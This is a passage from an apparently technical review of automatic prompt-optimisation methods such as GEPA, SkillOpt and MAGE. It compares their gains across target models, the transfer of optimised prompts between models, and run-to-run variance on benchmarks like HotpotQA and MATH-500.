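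GEPA made no progress on HotpotQA in the two-model study, although it gained 20 points there with Qwen3-8B in its own evaluation. The tasks differed, however. In GEPA's own evaluation, the system had to search Wikipedia for the relevant articles. In the two-model study, each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and the models already tended to give short answers. It is therefore hard to tell from a benchmark's name how much a better prompt could raise the score.

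The gain on MATH-500 fits the "can but doesn't" explanation. With GEPA's prompt, DeepSeek gained 18 correct answers and lost four. In 12 of the 18, the baseline had reached its 4,096-token limit without giving an answer the scoring program could read. In the other six, it had given an equivalent answer in the wrong form, such as 106 instead of 106 degrees. The records contain no case in which the new prompt corrected visibly wrong mathematics.

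SkillOpt's loss on HotpotQA with DeepSeek also came mostly from the form of the answers. Its one accepted edit added an instruction to include qualifiers, which led to answers such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" when the scoring program's reference answer was "8,211". The edit raised the selection score by 0.8 points, well within selection noise, and lowered the test score by 6.2. With Qwen, an edit raised the selection score by 15.6 points but lowered the test score by 3.2.

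Gains also depend on the starting prompt. In a pilot on HotpotQA that began with a carefully written prompt, GEPA returned that prompt unchanged and SkillOpt rejected all 20 proposed edits.

### Repeating a search for another model

Other pairs of models have shown less agreement. Zhang and colleagues repeated their 72 runs with Amazon's Nova Lite as the target. The table gives the unoptimised prompt's score on each task and each method's average change from it, in points.

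| Task | Unoptimised prompt | APE | OPRO | EvoPrompt | Promptbreeder | DSPy-style | PROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench | 80.4 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 70.7 | −1.3 | −0.7 | −1.0 | +2.1 | −1.6 | −0.7 |
| WildBench | 64.6 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.7 | +1.0 | −4.4 | 0.0 |
| XSum | 73.5 | +0.4 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

On HelpSteer2, all six methods raised Claude Haiku's score, but five of them lowered Nova Lite's. The exception was Promptbreeder, which raised it by 2.1 points. Across the whole table, 14 of the 24 changes are losses, seven are gains and three are zero, with a mean of −0.4 points. Most differences are small enough to be noise, but the contrast with Haiku on HelpSteer2 is consistent across methods. On the "can but doesn't" account, Nova Lite either couldn't produce the useful structure or already produced it, but the scores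 don't show which.

Mitra and Mahmud also found that gains differed between target models, although GPT-5 wrote the revisions for both. On the instruction-following task IFBench, accuracy rose from 42.9 to 66.7 per cent with GPT-4.1 Mini but only from 40.5 to 45.2 with the older GPT-4o-mini. On PUPA, the privacy task, it rose by 26.3 points with GPT-4.1 Mini and by 10.5 with GPT-4o-mini. The tests had about 40 questions each and each search ran once, so neither difference between the models is conclusive by itself. But both go against the expectation that newer models gain less from a better prompt.

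In an informal test of forecasting prompts, Benjamin Wilson, an engineer at the forecasting platform Metaculus, found gains with GPT-4.1 but none with DeepSeek-R1. The two best prompts for GPT-4.1 scored 21.5 and 19.7, compared with 15.0 for the control prompt. With DeepSeek-R1, they scored 16.3 and 18.1, compared with 20.3 for the control. The uncertainties range from about four to seven points, so both results could be due to chance.

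There is less evidence on the strongest models. Gong and Wen included GPT-5.2 but combined its results with those of other models. Nottingham's blog post *The Bitter Lesson Eats 'System Prompt Optimization with Meta-Learning'* describes an informal run with Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics questions. Every prompt scored 100 per cent, so the optimiser model, GPT-4o-mini, had no errors to analyse. It invented faults such as vagueness and wrote longer and longer prompts, which did not change the score. This shows only that those questions were too easy for Claude Opus 4.5, and harder tasks could still leave room for improvement. None of the studies compared here optimised prompts for a flagship model of late 2026.

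### Moving a finished prompt to another model

A developer who changes models may want to keep the old prompt instead of running a new search. Marchenko and Somov tested such reuse with four optimised prompts, each of which had significantly raised Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on the group of examples where the seed prompt did worst. Two GEPA prompts were for detecting toxic comments in Amharic, and one prompt each from APE and GEPA was for detecting contradictions in a genre of text called "verbatim".

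Marchenko and Somov ran the four prompts unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. With the seed prompt, both models were about as accurate as Gemma and mostly did poorly on the same groups. None of the gains carried over. With GPT-4o-mini, all four prompts did worse than the seed, and the two for contradictions did significantly worse. With Qwen3-235B, three did worse, one of them significantly, and the fourth made no difference. In all eight comparisons, the effect was significantly smaller than with Gemma, by 3.8 to 9.8 points.

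Lucky selection can't explain this, because it would make a gain shrink towards zero but wouldn't turn it into a significant loss. Marchenko and Somov conclude that the prompts fitted Gemma's particular errors. They support this with 25 other prompts for detecting toxic comments, many of which changed how readily a model called a comment toxic. They measured these effects very reliably on each model, but the effects on Gemma and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of only 0.28, so wording that made one model stricter often didn't do the same to the other.

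Gains can also be unstable within a task. One of GEPA's prompts raised Gemma's accuracy on Amharic by 6.1 points, but accuracy on German fell slightly and became the lowest of any language. A developer who looked only at the lowest score would have seen a gain of 2.4 points.

The evidence on transfer comes from only four prompts and two tasks, so it can't show how often gains carry over to another model. Testing this is cheap, though. Marchenko and Somov spent less than $2.50 per task running the relevant prompts on a second model.

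### Repeating the same search

A second run can give a different result even with the same task and target model. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) measured this with GPT-4o-mini on difficult arithmetic problems, using 30 training and 50 test questions. MAGE adds three parts to a search like GEPA's: a memory of earlier searches, an evaluator that adjusts itself during the run, and a rule that selects candidates for accuracy, brevity and safety together. One experiment added only the selection rule and increased the number of candidates per round from three to five.

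| Prompt or method | Runs | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 5 | 62.4 | 2.7 |
| Fixed prompt written for mathematics | 5 | 70.0 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 5 | 34.0 | 7.0 |
| New selection rule, three candidates | 5 | 39.3 | 4.7 |
| New selection rule, five candidates | 3 | 55.6 | 17.5 |
| All three MAGE parts | 5 | 46.4 | 7.3 |

With five candidates instead of three, mean accuracy rose by 16.3 points and the standard deviation grew 3.7 times. (Singh gives the gain as 21.6 points, but that figure compares the five-candidate version with GEPA.) A larger pool might do both because it gives a search more chances to find a good idea and more ways to go wrong. With only three runs, the five-candidate mean has a standard error of about ten points, so the rise in accuracy could be chance. The evidence for a wider spread is somewhat better, because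 such a large difference in spread, in either direction, would occur about 3 per cent of the time if both versions varied equally.

Singh also argues that the parts of MAGE interact, so the spread of the full system can't be predicted from its parts, but the calculation offered in support gives no sign of an interaction. It adds GEPA's standard deviation of 7.0 to the 2.8 of the version with only the new evaluator, and contrasts the total of 9.8 with the observed 7.3. When sources of variation are independent, their variances add, not their standard deviations. The expected standard deviation is therefore the square root of 7.0² + 2.8², or about 7.5, which is close to the observed value.

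All the GEPA and MAGE versions in the table scored below the seed prompt. Singh blames overfitting to the 30 training questions, which is plausible but hard to confirm. In the example shown, the seed scored 33 per cent on the training questions and 62 per cent on the test, so the two sets may have differed in difficulty or scoring. The drop was specific to this task. On a set of logic puzzles, GEPA averaged 79.2 per cent over five runs, the same as OPRO, whose results were stable because it returned the seed prompt unchanged every time.

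Gains can be large and repeatable when one simple rule is enough. In another of Singh's experiments, a small 1.5-billion-parameter model acting as a phone assistant had to call a taxi-booking tool for each of 20 requests. It did so for only one before optimisation. MAGE reached 90 to 100 per cent after two rounds in all five runs, with prompts that were worded differently but meant much the same. Because every request needed the same tool, any prompt that told the model to always use it would have worked.

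The two-model study of GEPA and SkillOpt repeated all its searches with Qwen3.8-27B. Three of the four searches produced a different final text the second time. On MATH-500, the ranking of the methods also changed.

| Prompt | Accuracy, first run (%) | Failed requests | Accuracy, second run (%) | Failed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80.4 | 40 | 82.8 | 1 |
| GEPA | 85.2 | 26 | 90.4 | 1 |
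| SkillOpt | 86.4 | 24 | 86.4 | 9 |
| Written by hand | 83.2 | 30 | 86.8 | 1 |

SkillOpt was ahead of GEPA in the first run and behind it in the second. Server failures caused some of the change, because each failed request counts as a wrong answer. In the first run, GEPA's prompt had 14 fewer failed requests than the baseline out of 250, which could account for its whole gain of 4.8 points. In the second run, GEPA's prompt and the baseline each had one failed request, so failures can't explain GEPA's gain of 7.6 points. On HotpotQA, GEPA returned the seed prompt both times, while SkillOpt lowered the score by 0.3 points in the first run and 3.2 in the second.

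With so much variation, a few repeats aren't enough to tell similar methods apart. If the standard deviation between runs is seven points, as it was for GEPA in Singh's arithmetic test, a comparison needs about 31 runs per method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of five points. Zhang and colleagues ran each method three times on each task.

A prompt that does well in repeated tests may still be sensitive to small changes in its wording. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers about medical records changed when a language model paraphrased the prompt. Higher accuracy didn't guarantee steadier answers. When they added steadiness to the score that the search maximises, an aim similar to TARE's, answers changed less often, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy.
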